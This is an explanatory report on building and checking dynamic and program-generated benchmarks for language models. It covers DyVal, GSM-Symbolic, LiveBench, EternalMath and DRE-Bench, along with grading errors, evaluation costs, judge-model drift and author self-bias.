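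A program can generate questions without grading the answers, or grade answers to questions that people wrote. For example, a program could fill in a template such as "Write a letter to your landlord about a broken heater" with different people and problems, and a judge model could grade the responses. In a mathematics contest, people write the problems, but a program can check the final answers. In both cases somebody first has to write the program, and a program can only grade responses whose correctness it can check.

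### Turning a random graph into a question

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, had one program write each question and calculate its answer. The program first draws a tree of linked calculations. The nodes at the bottom get random numbers from 1 to 10, and every other node gets a random operation on the nodes below it. The program then works out the values from the bottom up and describes each node in a sentence. A small tree might look like this:

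| Node | What the program draws | Value | Sentence in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The number 3 | 3 | The value of A is 3. |
| B | The number 5 | 5 | The value of B is 5. |
| C | The number 8 | 8 | The value of C is 8. |
| D | The number 2 | 2 | The value of D is 2. |
| E | Multiplication of A and B | 15 | E is the product of A and B. |
| F | Subtraction of D from C | 6 | F is C minus D. |
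| G | Addition of E and F | 21 | G is the sum of E and F. |

The question ends with "What is the value of G?" and the answer key is 21. The program can make the question harder by adding levels to the tree, inserting irrelevant sentences or describing the nodes in random order.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues also calculate how often two random trees are identical. If a tree has L numbers at the bottom and I operations above them, with n possible numbers and k possible operations, the chance is

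P = 1 / (kᴵ × nᴸ)

Random generation makes repeats unlikely only if the questions are complicated enough. With six operations and ten numbers to choose from, the chance of generating a particular tree like the one above is 1 in 6³ × 10⁴, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Adding one more level makes it 1 in 28 trillion. But the easiest setting uses only two numbers and one operation, so there are 600 possible trees. A set of 500 questions at that level would contain about 200 pairs with the same calculation, unless the program adds some other variation.

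DyVal covers seven tasks in arithmetic, algebra, logic and graphs. GPT-4 did best among the 2023 models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score in arithmetic fell by 23% between the easiest and hardest levels. The two models had similar scores on easy questions but differed more on hard ones, so adjusting the difficulty helped to distinguish them.

### Templates and differences between versions

DyVal's questions read like exercises for a computer. To get more natural ones, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates. Annotators marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number and added conditions, such as a division having to give a whole number. A program then filled each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test.

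A program confirmed that each template reproduced the original answer when given the original numbers. People reviewed ten random questions from every template, 1,000 in all, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the center of the scores on the 50 new versions, which may be a sign of contamination. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

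Scores also differed between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but even slight inconsistency can produce such a spread. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its chance of success varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of one result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Differences between templates account for 0.09 of this, and differences between versions of the same template account for the other 0.07. The scores on the 50 versions have a standard deviation of √(0.07/100), or 2.6 points, and the best and worst are typically about 12 points apart.

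By the same figures, the extra versions add little precision. The score on one version of the test has a standard error of √(0.16/100), or 4 points. The score on all 5,000 questions still has a standard error of about 3 points, because the questions come from only 100 templates. An evaluator who wants more precision has to pay someone to write more templates.

### LiveBench and the use of recent material

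A program can build questions from recently published material. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) does this with mathematics contests, news articles, research abstracts, film plots and public datasets. In one task, a program adds common spelling mistakes to a new abstract and the model has to restore the text. The original abstract is the answer key, so nobody has to write one. Other tasks, such as logic puzzles that a program generates, are harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks.

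LiveBench includes only questions with an objectively correct answer because White and colleagues think human and model judges "break down when scoring hard questions." GPT-4o's poor results on JudgeBench support this view of model judges. LiveBench avoids such judging errors for the questions it includes.

Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. The newest questions stay private for a month. The other five sixths are public, so a developer who gathers training data shortly before releasing a model could still include most of the test. The replacements also tend to make the test harder, so scores from different updates are not directly comparable.

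The updates still need some human work, though less than a new set of expert questions. A program can renew the spelling task in moments with new abstracts, but 50 of the 90 new questions in the first update were spatial puzzles that people had written by hand. People also have to design new tasks when the old ones get too easy. To limit the work, White and colleagues keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and test them on about 200 new questions a month, or up to about 10,000 responses.

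LiveBench has since grown from 18 tasks in six categories to 21 datasets in seven categories, based on the recent leaderboard data for 58 models that *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) analyzed. The difficulty of its sources is a bigger concern than their age. LiveCodeBench supplied LiveBench's original coding questions. Vals AI runs LiveCodeBench itself, and its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page lists the benchmark as archived because scores have leveled off near the top. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52% on September 1, 2026. New contest problems are less likely to be in the training data, but they don't automatically get harder as models improve.

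### Changing existing questions by rule

A cheaper option is to keep an existing benchmark and have a program change the form of its questions. Chen, Tian and colleagues at the Hikvision Research Institute found that models often fail to notice when their own rewording has spoiled a question, and they propose using a program instead. Their Unbiased Evaluator has eight basic changes. Six are for multiple-choice questions, and the other two turn a mathematics question into a true-or-false or multiple-choice one.

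| Change | What the program does | What happens to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor hint | Tells the model to reply "N" if no option is correct | Stays the same |
| Distractor question | Adds a second question that doesn't fit the options | Stays the same |
| Answer removal | Replaces options with ones from other questions | Becomes "N" if the right option is gone |
| Option shuffling | Changes the order of the options | Follows the right option to its new place |
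| Label replacement | Replaces A, B, C and D with other labels | Changes to the new label |
| Binary transformation | Makes a true-or-false statement from each option | Becomes a list such as false, true, false, false |
| Question jitter | Changes the numbers and asks whether a given answer is right | Becomes true or false |
| Answer jitter | Adds slightly wrong numbers as other options | Becomes the label of the right number |

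The program can combine most of these changes. For example, it can shuffle the options, relabel them and remove the correct one, and still determine that the answer is "N." It applies each change with a 50% chance, except binary transformation, which it applies with a 10% chance and never combines with another change.

Chen, Tian and colleagues repeated their earlier probe on the rule-based changes to compare them with rewording by a model. The table shows the correlation between a model's accuracy in an MMLU subject and agreement among the four models that the answer key was wrong.

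| Model | After the model reworded the questions | After the rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −0.38 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.41 | 0.10 |

The tendency to reject more answer keys in weak subjects nearly disappeared with the rules. Over-confidence, where only the model that reworded the question still accepts the key, stayed roughly constant as the program changed more questions. This is good evidence against the kind of author self-bias that the probe tests for, although the probe still relies on the models' opinions.

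Nine people also checked 500 changed questions and accepted 99.3% to 99.9% of the answers, depending on the dataset. That is high for MMLU, which the same paper describes as ambiguous in places. The reviewers may have checked mainly whether the change preserved the original answer, in which case any errors in the original would remain.

One of the published examples shows how a rule can go wrong. The question asks which statement "best explains" why a tree branch floats on water. The program replaced the right option with "parasitism" and changed the key to "N." But another option says that wood is light, and a sensible person might well choose it as the best explanation left. Removing the right option is safe when the others are plainly false, but questions that ask for the best answer often include options that are partly true.

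### When the altered question is harder

All seven models that Chen, Tian and colleagues tested did worse on the changed questions, by 5 to 22 points. On MMLU, Gemini 2.0 fell from 86.2% to 73.6% and Yi-1.5-34B from 77.7% to 56.7%. The order of the models hardly changed, except that Llama moved slightly ahead of Mistral. The researchers take these drops as signs of both contamination and limits in the models' ability.

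Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new format is also harder for a model that has never seen the questions. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% when there are four options. Suppose it instead has to judge four statements as true or false, and gets credit only if all four verdicts are right. If it guesses each one separately, it succeeds on only 1 in 16 of the questions it doesn't know, so its score falls 7.5 points, to 62.5%, even though it hadn't memorized any of the questions.

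A control group of questions would help to separate the two causes. The evaluator could apply the same changes to questions that people published after the models' training ended:

contamination effect ≈ drop on old questions − drop on new questions

If changing the questions lowers a model's score by 15 points on the old questions and 11 on the new ones, only about 4 points of the drop suggest contamination. This comparison requires people to supply new questions that are similar to the old ones in subject and difficulty. A claim about memorization needs the comparison, but a ranking only needs the change to make the test harder by the same amount for every model.

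### Private tests from new papers

A program can also make questions from research papers without understanding them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes ArxivRoll, which builds a new private test every six months from papers recently posted on the preprint site arXiv. In its three tasks, the model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with missing sentences or choose the passage that comes next. The right answer comes from the source paper. After the evaluation, Liang and colleagues publish the test and never use it again.

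The method is fairly stable. Across 32 versions of the computer science test built from the same papers, Llama 3 8B's scores had a standard deviation of less than 1 point. The model rankings correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.76 for ordering sentences, 0.73 for choosing the next passage and 0.61 for filling gaps. These results are reasonable for a test that doesn't need people to write questions, but restoring a paper's text is a narrow skill, and some shuffled sentences may make sense in more than one order.

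Liang and colleagues also try to measure how much public benchmarks overrate a model. For a public and a private test in the same field, their index uses

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets an index of 0.67. But the private test may be harder, so a model can get a high index even if its developer did not cheat. Anything else that lowers the private score, including a failure to read the model's answers, also raises the index. A high index is therefore weak evidence that a particular developer cheated.

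### Questions from recent theorems

*EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a much closer reading of its sources, which are about 400 recent mathematics papers. A language model looks for theorems that lead to a definite number and turns each into a template, which a second step translates into Python code. The program picks values, calculates the answer and rejects questions that fail its checks. The process produced 891 templates.

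One template uses a theorem about the "energy" of a graph, which is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix. The graph's vertices are all the ways to arrange n objects, where n is a prime number, and its edges come from the permutations that move all n objects around in a single cycle. According to the theorem,

energy = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (n − 1)!

For n = 181, the answer is a number with hundreds of digits. A model can write it as 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, because the grading program recognizes equivalent expressions.

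The code only evaluates the formula, so it repeats any mistake that the language model made when reading the theorem. The checks in this template require that n is on a list of primes, that the code runs and that the result is positive. A stronger check would calculate a small case directly. For n = 3, there are six arrangements, and the graph is two separate triangles. Each triangle has eigenvalues 2, −1 and −1, so the total energy is 2 × 4 = 8. The formula also gives 2² × 2! = 8. A program could make this comparison for any theorem that has a small case.

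Ma and colleagues had experts solve 100 random questions from scratch, and 98% of the answers agreed. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 93% to almost 100%. Even so, this compares well with Humanity's Last Exam, where some answers are disputed. Each finished problem cost less than $10 in model calls at Gemini 3 Pro prices, compared with $200 in prize money for each public question in that exam. The $10 does not include the experts' time or the work of building the system.

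GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 49.4%, and most of the other models scored below 40%. Giving GPT-5.2 a Python interpreter raised its score only to 51.6%, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. More surprisingly, showing models the exact theorem also helped only a little. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with multi-step reasoning. However, questions like the one about graph energy should become easy once a model is given the formula, so it would be worth checking whether some of the other questions are unclear.

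Language models still write the templates and the code, so author self-bias remains possible. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the tested models, and the cost estimate suggests that it also did some of the writing. If so, it could misread a theorem in the same way when writing a question and when answering it, and its wrong answer could be scored as correct. The expert audit limits how common such errors can be, but it does not show which models benefit from them.

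### Hand-written programs for abstract puzzles

People can write both the program that generates a question and the program that solves it, so that no model writes any part of the question. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for DRE-Bench, which has 36 tasks and more than 3,000 puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. In one task, the rule moves an object by 1 to 30 squares. The grading program accepts only an exact match.

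The tasks have four levels of difficulty. The first involves size, number and shape, and the second involves movement, rotation and symmetry. The third involves sorting, categories or planning, and the fourth uses physical ideas such as gravity and reflection. The table shows the average percentage of correct grids.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 8.0 |
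| o1 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 28.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini | 45.5 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 10.6 |

These models are now old, but the results show that writing a separate program for each rule lets the evaluator change one thing at a time. Claude 3.7 got 82% of the puzzles right when objects moved up and 95% when they moved down, but only 48% when they moved left and 44% when they moved right. A set of unrelated puzzles would probably not have revealed this weakness.

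Yang, Chen and colleagues describe their answers as 100% correct because code produces them. This is true only if people programmed the rule correctly and the examples allow no other rule. If a block moves three squares to the right in every example and always ends at the edge, "move three squares" and "move to the edge" both fit. A model that picks the second rule has reasoned well but may get no credit. Writing the programs also takes a lot of work, which Yang, Chen and colleagues say is the main obstacle to adding tasks.

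### Correct answers that the program misses

Before a program can compare an answer with the key, it has to find the answer in the response. DyVal required models to put their answers inside three pairs of angle brackets. Flan-T5-large, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B scored exactly zero on all seven tasks. Two of those tasks have only "true" and "false" as answers, so guessing should have earned about 50% on them. Failure to use the brackets seems a more likely reason for scores of exactly zero than poor training data or contamination, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues suggest as the reason some of these models did so badly after doing well on other benchmarks.

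ArxivRoll probably has the same problem. Its published example of the sentence-ordering task has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1.3% and 3.4%, depending on the field. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 29%. Liang and colleagues limited responses to 50 tokens and looked for an exact match, so a model that explains its reasoning first would run out of tokens before answering. Qwen2.5-72B, which has the highest value on their index of overrating, also scored below 25% on this task.

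Missed answers lower some models' scores more than others', because some models follow formatting instructions better. If two models each solve 80% of the questions, but the program can't read 10% of one model's correct answers, that model scores 72%. LiveBench also asks for answers in a fixed format, and White and colleagues acknowledge that this tests instruction-following as well as the intended skill.

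An evaluator can easily detect this bias by counting the responses without a readable answer and having a person look at a sample of them. A score far below what guessing would produce is another clear sign. A language model can also extract the final answer from a long response, which is much easier than judging whether the answer is right.

The comparison can also contain errors. DyVal accepts a number within about 0.01% of the correct one, but the formula in the paper divides the error by the correct answer instead of by its absolute value. If the correct answer is negative, the result is also negative, so the formula accepts any response. The code may handle this correctly, but testing the grading program on a few deliberately wrong answers takes minutes and would catch such a mistake.

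### What models can learn from a generator

Changing the numbers in a question stops a model from reusing a memorized answer, but the model can still learn the procedure. Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on questions from DyVal's generator, and its scores rose on all seven tasks. Its scores also rose on six other benchmarks, including GSM8K, so it had learned something useful beyond the format. But a developer who trains on questions from the published generator still gains an advantage over one who doesn't.

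For some templates, a model needs to learn very little to answer every question. Once it knows the formula for graph energy, it can answer the EternalMath question for every prime number in the program's list. Replacing 181 with 179 still tests the same fact. EternalMath can draw on new theorems and LiveBench can replace whole tasks, but a fixed set of templates gradually becomes less useful for testing models.

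Rules also limit what the test measures. DyVal's hardest questions require patience with many small steps, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the average of 82 human participants on most of the mathematics and logic tasks. This result is weak evidence of how the models compare with people at choosing a good method for an unfamiliar problem. EternalMath leaves out theorems that only show that something exists, as well as proofs, because neither gives a number to check.

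Open-ended writing and advice are the hardest tasks for a program to check. In LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, models summarize or simplify a news article under conditions such as a word limit. The program checks only those conditions, so a dull or misleading summary can get full marks. There is no exact answer that a program could use to check whether a summary is fair or whether advice suits the person who asked for it.

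### Which weaknesses evaluators can repair

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that dynamic tests are worth using despite these problems. It calls their remaining weaknesses "tractable" and those of static tests "structural." It points out that scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when the options are reordered, the question is reworded or a distraction is added. It attributes these drops to the use of fixed questions when models train on much of the web, and recommends generating new questions at test time.

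The argument is convincing for several of the faults described above. Evaluators can fix a program that misreads answers, remove repeated questions and measure whether a change has made the test harder. If a fixed test leaks, better grading can't make its questions new again. Learned templates are harder to deal with, because new questions rule out contamination by exact copies but models can still learn the template, and somebody has to keep writing new templates.

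The argument is weakest for tasks without an exact answer. Even with better code, a program can't determine which of two letters to a landlord is more persuasive, and a test made only of program-checked questions will favor models that are good at work that a program can check. An evaluator who wants to measure writing or advice still has to use a judge model or pay people to grade the responses.

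## Comparing the cost of a round and checking its scores

The price of a round determines how often an evaluator can afford to run a new one. That price covers the questions, the tested models' responses, grading and human checks. The totals below assume 1,000 questions and 60 models per round, roughly the scale of LLMEval-Fair. They are illustrative because they combine prices from projects with different tasks and dates.

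### Writing 1,000 questions

A set of 1,000 new expert questions would cost $200,000 at $200 in prize money each, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Screening 1,000 existing exam questions would cost $620 at LLMEval-Fair's rate of $0.62 each.

Language models can write questions for much less than human writers can. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchMaker, the question generator used in the Silencer experiments. Each question costs half a cent with GPT-4o mini and 8.2 cents with GPT-4o, so 1,000 questions cost $5 to $82. GPT-4o mini takes about 0.4 minutes per question, or less than seven hours for 1,000.

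YourBench makes tests from documents that the user supplies. Several models write questions and quote the passages that support the answers. A program then drops near-duplicates and questions whose quotations don't closely match the source. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to imitate seven MMLU subjects. Each set took under 5 minutes and cost under $2 to make. The published standard errors imply that the sets had between 70 and 1,850 questions each, about 5,600 in total, which puts the average price of 1,000 questions below $3.

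Questions in *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) cost more because they have to meet stricter conditions. The benchmark tests whether a model asks for clarification when a question about company accounts has two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. GPT-5 read a passage from a company filing and wrote an ambiguous question, the intended answer and the information that settles the ambiguity. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini then made ten attempts to answer without that information. If at least two attempts produced the intended reading and answer, the system dropped the question.

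GPT-5 found a usable ambiguity in only 11.5% of the passages, but 98.5% of the resulting questions survived the ten attempts. The price of an accepted question is therefore

cost per passage / share of passages accepted = $0.035 / 0.113 = $0.31

or about $309 for 1,000. This figure covers only the fees for model calls, which Wang and colleagues measured in small runs of 20 and 6 passages. It leaves out the computing needed to collect the filings and the human spot checks on 10% to 20% of the accepted questions. At $2.50 to $3.75 per check, the price of a human label in the earlier examples, those checks would add $250 to $750, and finance experts would probably charge more.

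A shortage of suitable source material can also limit the number of questions, even when there is money for more. A set of 1,000 questions would need about 8,850 passages. The generator could produce only 36 questions about accounting policy, such as when a company records revenue.

### Running the tested models

Every design has to pay for 60,000 responses. The FinInteract study lists GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A response with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens then costs

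500 × $1.25 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0206

The round would cost about $1,240. If the models produced 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answers instead, it would cost about $12,040. At GPT-4o mini's prices, the short responses would cost $77. A real round mixes cheap and expensive models, and tasks that take an agent hours can cost far more than these figures.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But newer models often do better when they reason for longer, and Cottier expects thorough evaluation of them to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, even though the price of a given score on the GPQA Diamond subset has fallen considerably. An evaluator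 can therefore expect to test models of last year's ability for less, but a round that includes the newest models may not get cheaper.

### Grading 60,000 responses

A judge model that grades each response once makes 60,000 judgments. If it compares every pair of models on every question, it makes

(60 × 59 / 2) × 1,000 = 1,770,000 comparisons

At the prices Soumik reports, these comparisons cost $1,770 with Gemini 2.5 Flash ($0.001 each) and $26,550 with Claude Sonnet 4 ($0.015 each). Both prices already cover two calls, one for each order of the responses. Comparing longer responses than those in Soumik's tests would cost more. At the same prices, 60,000 single grades would cost $60 to $900. The true cost is probably lower, because a single grade needs only one call and a shorter prompt.

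Few evaluators need to compare every pair of models. If each model faces about six opponents of similar strength, as in Auto-Arena, the number of comparisons falls to 180,000 and the cost falls to between $180 and $2,700.

Human grading of all 60,000 responses would cost $150,000 to $225,000, at $2.50 to $3.75 each. With three graders per response, the work would take 6,000 to 9,000 hours, or 7.5 to 11 weeks for twenty people working full time.

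### Human checks and the total

Evaluators still need human labels to check a judge model's scores. Fifty labels for each tested model cost $7,500 to $11,250 in total. If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of the responses, the correction to one model's score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so 50 labels can reveal only a large bias. An evaluator who mainly cares about the leading models could instead buy 200 labels for each of the top ten, which would cost $5,000 to $7,500 and halve the margin of error for those models.

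The answer key also needs checking. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to solve a question, 200 checks cost $5,000. The table combines these assumptions, using 50 labels per model wherever a judge grades the answers and 200 key checks wherever there is an answer key.

| Design | Questions | Running the models | Grading | Human checks | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
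| New expert questions, code grading | $200,000 | $1,240–$12,040 | Almost nothing | $5,000 | $206,000–$217,000 |
| Screened exam questions, one judge grade per response | $620 | $1,240–$12,040 | $60–$900 | $12,500–$16,250 | $14,000–$30,000 |
| Model-written questions with a key, one judge grade per response | $5–$309 | $1,240–$12,040 | $60–$900 | $12,500–$16,250 | $14,000–$29,000 |
| Model-written open questions, judge comparisons of all pairs | $5–$309 | $1,240–$12,040 | $1,770–$26,550 | $7,500–$11,250 | $11,000–$50,000 |
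| Model-written open questions, human grading | $5–$309 | $1,240–$12,040 | $150,000–$225,000 | Part of grading | $151,000–$237,000 |
| Program-generated questions, code grading | $0–$10,000 | $1,240–$12,040 | Almost nothing | $5,000 | $6,000–$27,000 |

The highest price for program-generated questions is EternalMath's, at less than $10 per problem in model calls. None of the totals includes wages for the people who write the software and run the evaluation.

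When a judge grades each response once, the human checks cost more than everything else combined. Without them, an evaluator could run a round for about $1,300 but would have little idea whether the scores were right.

### Replacing the judge between rounds

If a provider withdraws the judge model or the evaluator wants a better one, the safest way to keep old and new scores comparable is to have the new judge regrade the saved responses from every earlier round. Regrading ten rounds costs $600 to $9,000 with single grades and $17,700 to $265,500 with all pairs. The evaluator can reuse the old human labels to measure the new judge's errors, because they are verdicts on the same responses.

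A cheaper option is to link the two sets of scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends that the new judge first grade a fixed set of "anchor" responses on the same subject. The invented scores below show three possible results.

| Anchor response | Old judge | Stricter new judge | New judge with a different order | New judge that sees no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
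| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The stricter judge takes one point off every response, so the evaluator can link the scores by adding one point to each of that judge's scores. If the new judge prefers B to A, no single adjustment can restore the old order, and the evaluator has to regrade the old responses. A judge that gives all three responses the same score is useless for this test, and the evaluator should withhold its results. The paper also found that a newer judge is not predictably stricter or more lenient than an older one.

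The evaluator should test the new judge for bias as well. Xu, Zeng and colleagues studied fifteen judges and found that cheap models strongly preferred elaborate responses, while frontier models did not. A length correction that helped the old judge could therefore make a better judge less accurate.

### How long a trained judge stays useful

Keeping the same judge avoids these problems, but its accuracy may decline as the tested models improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges they had trained for grading. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group of mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained the judges on pairs of responses by the same model, one right and one wrong.

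The table gives the range of results for three base models and three training methods on the mathematics problems.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on weak models' responses moves from grading weak models to grading strong ones | −6.2 to −0.9 points |
| A judge trained on strong models' responses replaces it for grading strong models | +0.3 to +7.6 points |
| The same replacement for grading weak models | −3.3 to +2.1 points |
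| A judge moves from questions in its training data to new questions, with new responses in both cases | −10.2 to +0.6 points |

Retraining improved the judge's grading of strong responses in all nine cases and did little harm to its grading of weak ones, so an evaluator can use the retrained judge to regrade old rounds. An old judge also handled the change from weak to strong models better when Singh and colleagues continued to train it on newer responses instead of starting again.

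The drop on new questions is especially important for dynamic evaluation because a test on familiar questions will overstate the judge's accuracy, even if the drop does not grow from round to round.

These judges had at most 24 billion parameters. A frontier model that grades from a prompt alone may stay accurate for longer. But Li found that judges accept more failed solutions from more capable agents, which suggests that evaluators should recheck frontier judges too.

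### Checking the answer key first

The evaluator should check the answer key before paying for 60,000 responses, because a wrong key affects every later step. Experts should solve a random sample without seeing the key. If they find 20 errors in 200 questions, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%, so the full set has about 70 to 150 faulty questions.

A judge model can help find errors but cannot replace this sample. Yuan, Feng and colleagues reviewed 80 BenchMaker questions by hand and found six (7.5%) that were faulty, three with wrong answers and three that were confusing. Their judge model flagged five questions, including only three of the six faulty ones.

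A high share of valid questions doesn't guarantee correct answers. For YourBench, 20 trained annotators reviewed about 2,000 questions and accepted roughly 85% as clear, sensible and answerable from the source, but they judged the questions more than the answers. Questions written by o3-mini had the highest acceptance rate, 96%, but also the lowest diversity, so an evaluator who selects only for validity may get a narrow test.

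BenchMaker's ten criteria cover more of what can go wrong with a generated test.

| Criterion | How Yuan, Feng and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | A judge model's score, adjusted for the length of its explanation |
| Relevance to the task | The same kind of adjusted score |
| Variety of words | How evenly the test uses different words |
| Variety of meaning | Average distance between numerical representations of the questions |
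| Variety of model behavior | How often two questions produce different patterns of right and wrong answers across models |
| Control of difficulty | Correlation between difficulty labels and models' error rates |
| Upper limit of difficulty | Models' error rate on the hardest part of the test |
| Effectiveness | Correlation between models' scores on the test and on a human-written benchmark |
| Robustness | Correlation between scores on tests from differently worded instructions |
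| Efficiency | Money and time per question |

Correctness scores are adjusted for explanation length because the judge, o3-mini, gave lower scores when it wrote longer explanations, even for MATH questions with reliable answers. The scores are relative to the human benchmark, which is set at 1, so they don't give the share of correct answers. BenchMaker's language questions, for example, scored 1.032. The list has no criterion for author self-bias, which requires a separate test.

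### Exchanging author and judge models

When one model both writes the questions and grades the responses, the evaluator can tell author self-bias from self-preference by reassigning one job at a time and keeping everything else the same. The table shows model A's lead over model B in an invented example.

| | A grades | B grades |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the questions | 8 points | 5 points |
| B writes the questions | 2 points | −1 point |

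Changing the question writer from A to B lowers A's lead by 6 points with either judge, and changing the judge from A to B lowers it by 3 points with either set of questions. The average of the four results, 3.5 points, is a fair estimate of A's real lead only if A and B favor themselves equally, so it helps to add a third model that writes questions and grades answers but does not compete.

Exchanging judges is cheap because the evaluator can reuse the responses. Changing the author requires new questions and new responses, and a small second set of questions will reveal only a large effect. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the change in A's lead between two sets of 200 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin is about 4 points. To save money, the evaluator can give the second set only to the author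 models and a few others.

The same test is useful for other jobs, such as screening questions. In FinInteract, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini screened out questions that they could answer without clarification. When models had to answer immediately, these two models got 0.6% right, compared with an average of 10.0% for models from six other companies. The screening therefore put the author's own model family at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the screening on a sample of questions with models from other companies.

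### Google's advice on auditing judges

An exchange can show that two judges disagree, but not which one is right. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes advice on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends having the judge grade the same output several times. If the scores vary widely, the grading instructions are probably too vague.

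A consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time, so Google also recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with those of experts. The comparison should use a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, because a lenient judge can agree with the experts on most responses and still accept the incorrect ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges from nine providers, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticize the common reliance on raw agreement for the same reason.

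Google also recommends using separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and having at least two different models grade each output. Disagreement between the models is a cheap warning sign, but agreement is less reassuring than Google's advice implies, because Kohli found that judges often make the same mistakes.

### Repeating questions across rounds

New questions can be easier or harder than the old ones, even on the same subject. Eight models averaged 83% on the original social science questions and 48% on YourBench's version, but their average on anatomy rose from 66% to 73%. YourBench's questions were harder on average but not in every subject, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe them as consistently harder.

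An evaluator can detect such changes by reusing some private questions from one round in the next. Suppose model X scores 70% in the first round, both overall and on the questions that will be repeated. A newer model, Y, scores 75% overall in the second round but 82% on the repeated questions. Y leads X by 12 points on the same questions but by only 5 points overall, so the second round appears to be about 7 points harder.

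This estimate needs many repeated questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on a quarter of them, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 10 points. Using 400 would halve the margin but leave room for only 600 new questions.

Repeated questions can also leak, because the companies that run the tested models receive them. Y may have scored 82% because it had seen those questions in training. The evaluator can check this by giving the new questions to older models whose exact versions are still available, since those versions haven't changed since the earlier round. If five of them average 70% in both rounds, the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, and Y's high score on the repeated ones is suspicious. With 1,000 questions, this check takes 5,000 extra responses and costs roughly $100 to $1,000.

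### Comparing the ranking with a human one

The last check is to compare the ranking with one from human graders or a trusted human-written benchmark. Evaluators often summarize this comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which can be very high even when the most important places are wrong. If two rankings of ten models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (10 × 99) = 0.988

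An evaluator who wants to know which model is best can get the wrong answer even when the correlation is nearly perfect. The problem is worse with more models. In a round with 60 models, the best one could fall to tenth place and the correlation would still be above 0.997 if the others stayed in order.

BenchMaker's rankings of 21 models had an average correlation of 0.967 with those from human-written benchmarks. If a ranking placed the best model seventh and kept the others in order, its correlation would still be 0.973. BenchMaker's correlation therefore doesn't rule out an error of this kind, though it may not have made one.

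YourBench reports a correlation of 1.00 with the original MMLU subjects, based on only eight models. Their average scores over the seven subjects were as follows:

| Model | Original MMLU | YourBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
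| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

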